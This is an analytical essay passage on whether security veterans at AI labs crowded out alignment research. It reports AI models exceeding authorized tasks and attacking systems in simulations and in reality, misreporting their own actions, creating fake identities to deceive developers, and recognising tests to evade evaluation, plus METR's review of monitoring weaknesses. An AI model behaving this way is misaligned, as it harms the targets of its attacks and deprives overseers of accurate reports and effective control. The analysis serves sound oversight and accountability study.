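Some of the researchers who left OpenAI went to Anthropic. Leike joined in May 2024 to lead alignment research, and Schulman followed in August. Anthropic hired many more former officials over the next two years than OpenAI did, so an aversion to working with them does not explain the researchers' moves. The moves also show that researchers who leave one lab are not necessarily lost to alignment research.

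Mrinank Sharma, who led a team researching safeguards, resigned in February 2026. He wrote that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was to let values govern actions, and he blamed pressure to set aside what matters most. He did not name security staff as the source of that pressure.

Anthropic's published work on misalignment has grown since the veterans arrived. In October 2025, two months after the company announced its advisory council, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) concluded in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* that the company's deployed models posed a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of acting on their own in ways that contribute to a catastrophe. They also acknowledged that misuse had so far been the main reason the company's safety policy came into force. Anthropic released the report with an internal review and a review by METR. Ten months later, it published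 a 186-page risk report with a much longer section on misalignment.

More pages don't necessarily mean more research, since some of the growth comes from new rules about what Anthropic must publish. But if the advisory council had turned the company away from misalignment, this work would have been unlikely to expand in the year after the council was created.

### OpenAI's cancelled release of GPT-6.1 Astra

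A lab's priorities are clearest when a safety decision costs it money. OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in October 2026. CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) cites a 28 September Wall Street Journal report that the company had cancelled the release because of concerns its researchers raised during testing.

Saachi Jain said the model had done worse than its predecessor in two evaluations (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*). One measured whether it stayed within its authorized task, and the other whether it accurately reported what it had done. The two faults are worse together because a user can correct an agent that exceeds its task and admits it, but may not know about the problem if the agent hides it.

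Both faults are forms of misalignment. They did not require the involvement of criminals, and no foreign government had stolen anything. The release did not go ahead because of these faults, although on the crowding-out view a lab full of security veterans should be slow to act on such problems.

*Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) describes the commercial cost of the decision. The news came the day before OpenAI's annual developer conference, and some users promised to switch to Anthropic. Jackson considers whether OpenAI was trying to make its technology sound impressive, but notes that investors had been reacting badly to news about unsafe models.

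After the cancellation, OpenAI kept selling GPT-6 Astra. It said it would use the same base model for later versions of GPT-6 while trying to fix the failings, and it released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. On the day of the cancellation, Britain's AI Security Institute reported that GPT-6 Astra had carried out unauthorized attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. The model had created fake identities to deceive software developers and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews. It often appeared to detect that it was in a simulation, but it also attacked targets it had described as real. Cancelling the successor therefore doesn't show that the models still on sale were well aligned.

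Jackson objected mainly to OpenAI making the choice alone. A private company has strong financial reasons to release its best model, and a competitor with similar test results might choose differently.

Who inside OpenAI made the choice matters to the debate over security veterans. The public accounts credit researchers and Jain. The Safety and Security Committee had the authority to halt the release, but OpenAI has not disclosed whether the committee had to use it. If the committee took part, its influence could have come from Nakasone, from Kolter, or from Christiano, who had joined less than three weeks earlier. If it didn't, the veterans on OpenAI's staff either supported the cancellation, stayed out of it, or argued against it and lost.

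Only the last of these would fit the crowding-out thesis, and even then the veterans would have failed to displace a decision based on alignment tests. The case doesn't rule out less visible effects, such as a training schedule that left researchers too little time to align the model.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's alignment work had a less dramatic test that autumn. In *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, the company raised its estimate of the danger from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". On 20 October, METR published Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026).

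The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right about the low risk from its models as of July. They attributed the low risk mainly to the models not yet being capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

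If weak abilities are what keep people safe, the protection disappears as the models improve, unless alignment work improves at least as fast.

Anthropic's overall conclusion was stronger than any one kind of its evidence supported, which helps explain the doubts. The company concluded that severe, pervasive misalignment it didn't know about was "very unlikely". It drew on four kinds of evidence: experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately harmful training, an analysis of how it had trained the current models, and tests of their behavior. Taken separately, two of these supported only "unlikely" and the other two only "somewhat unlikely".

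Several weak pieces of evidence can justify a strong conclusion if they are independent. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of being misaligned, and each of four independent checks would miss a misaligned model half the time but always clear an aligned one. A model that passes all four has about a 6% chance of being misaligned (1 in 17). But if a single trick, such as recognizing a test, fools either all four checks or none, then passing four is no stronger evidence than passing one, and the chance is 33%. Anthropic's lines of evidence are probably partly independent, since a model that behaves well only in tests could distort both the test results and the company's experience with earlier models.

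METR also learned from examples withheld from the public version that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would have thought. Monitoring is the part of alignment work where former counterintelligence officers should be most useful, so either their experience had not been applied there or it was not enough. In the same report, Anthropic disclosed a similar failure in misuse prevention. For eleven months it had overlooked a gap in its classifiers for biological and chemical weapons. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that a well-run security operation crowded out alignment work.

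Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the company could have vetoed their review. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed no conclusions. According to METR, its staff who later worked inside the company agreed that catastrophic risk from automated research was low for the models Anthropic had on 15 July.

#### Blaming a misconfiguration

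After Claude models attacked real systems in the summer of 2026, Anthropic told Congress in a letter that the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration", not as evidence of misaligned goals. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) includes the letter in a list of criticisms by Nathan Calvin, who works on AI policy. Anthropic later retreated from the claim and publicly acknowledged alignment problems as well as a security failure.

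The letter is the clearest public example of a lab using a security explanation to play down misalignment. If legislators had accepted that explanation, they might have asked for better-isolated test computers rather than research into why the models attacked. Policy staff usually prepare letters to Congress, and Tarun Chhabra works in that part of the company, but nothing public connects him or any other veteran with this letter. A lawyer worried about liability would also have had reason to blame a misconfiguration.

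Amodei agreed that Anthropic could have handled the letter better. He attributed much of what Calvin disliked to a "basic theory of change that we have held for many years", which is that a lab must be among the leaders to raise standards for everyone else. Amodei and his co-founders adopted this theory long before Fontaine or the advisory council arrived. The theory gives Anthropic its own reason to build stronger models quickly, though Cotra notes that Anthropic and OpenAI reported slowing some training in 2026 to improve safety.

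### Comparing five labs

If veterans crowded out alignment work, labs with many of them should look worse on alignment than labs with few or none. There is no standard measure of alignment work, so the comparison relies on rough indicators. One is whether a lab took part in METR's early 2026 pilot, which assessed the risk of misaligned agents inside companies. Another is the lab's grade in the AI Safety Index, published by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on dangers from AI. The grades here are from the December 2025 edition, so they do not reflect the incidents of 2026.

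| Lab | Known security veterans in senior or advisory posts | In METR's pilot | Outside evaluators working inside the lab | Slowed training for safety in 2026 | Safety Index, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 13, ten of them only on the advisory council | Yes | Yes | Yes | C+ |
| OpenAI | 6 | Yes | Yes | Yes | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | None known | Yes | None known | None known | C |
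| Meta | None known, though one former White House cyber adviser works on policy | Yes | None known | None known | D |
| xAI | None known | Not named | None known | None known | D |

The two labs with the most national security veterans do best on every indicator. This is the opposite of what we would expect if veterans crowded out alignment work, but it does not show that veterans improve alignment research.

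Chance alone could produce this pattern fairly easily. If veterans had nothing to do with safety, the two labs that hired them would still take the top two places in the index one time in ten, because there are ten ways to pick two labs out of five. Researchers usually want odds of one in twenty or less before they take a pattern seriously. The other columns add little evidence, because a lab that is open with outside evaluators is likely to score well on an index that measures openness.

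Other factors could also explain why the same labs lead in both respects. OpenAI and Anthropic attract more spies, government customers and public scrutiny than xAI. Scrutiny gives them a reason both to hire former officials and to publish safety reports. Anthropic's founders cared about alignment before they hired anyone from the Pentagon. Labs that appear to have fewer veterans may just have announced fewer appointments.

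The indicators also have flaws. OpenAI and Anthropic slowed training partly because their agents had attacked other people's systems, so a lab with better-behaved models might have had less reason to slow down. The index also covers areas such as current harms and information sharing, so a lab can come first overall and still be badly prepared for loss of control, the risk that matters most here. Its panel gave no company more than a D for existential safety, the category closest to that risk.

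OpenAI and Anthropic have both security veterans and outside evaluators of their alignment work, so the presence of veterans does not always leave a lab with less outside scrutiny of that work than its rivals have. But five labs are far too few to estimate the veterans' average effect, or to detect a small one. Even if the veterans had reduced each lab's alignment research by a tenth, Anthropic and OpenAI could still have ranked highest of the five.

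A better test would be a lab that had operated for years before hiring its first group of former officials. Outsiders could compare its alignment staff, computing power and release decisions before and after the hires, and check whether these also changed over the same period at labs that hired no former officials. Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI could be such a case, but only if the lab had published its alignment headcount and computing budget before the officials arrived.
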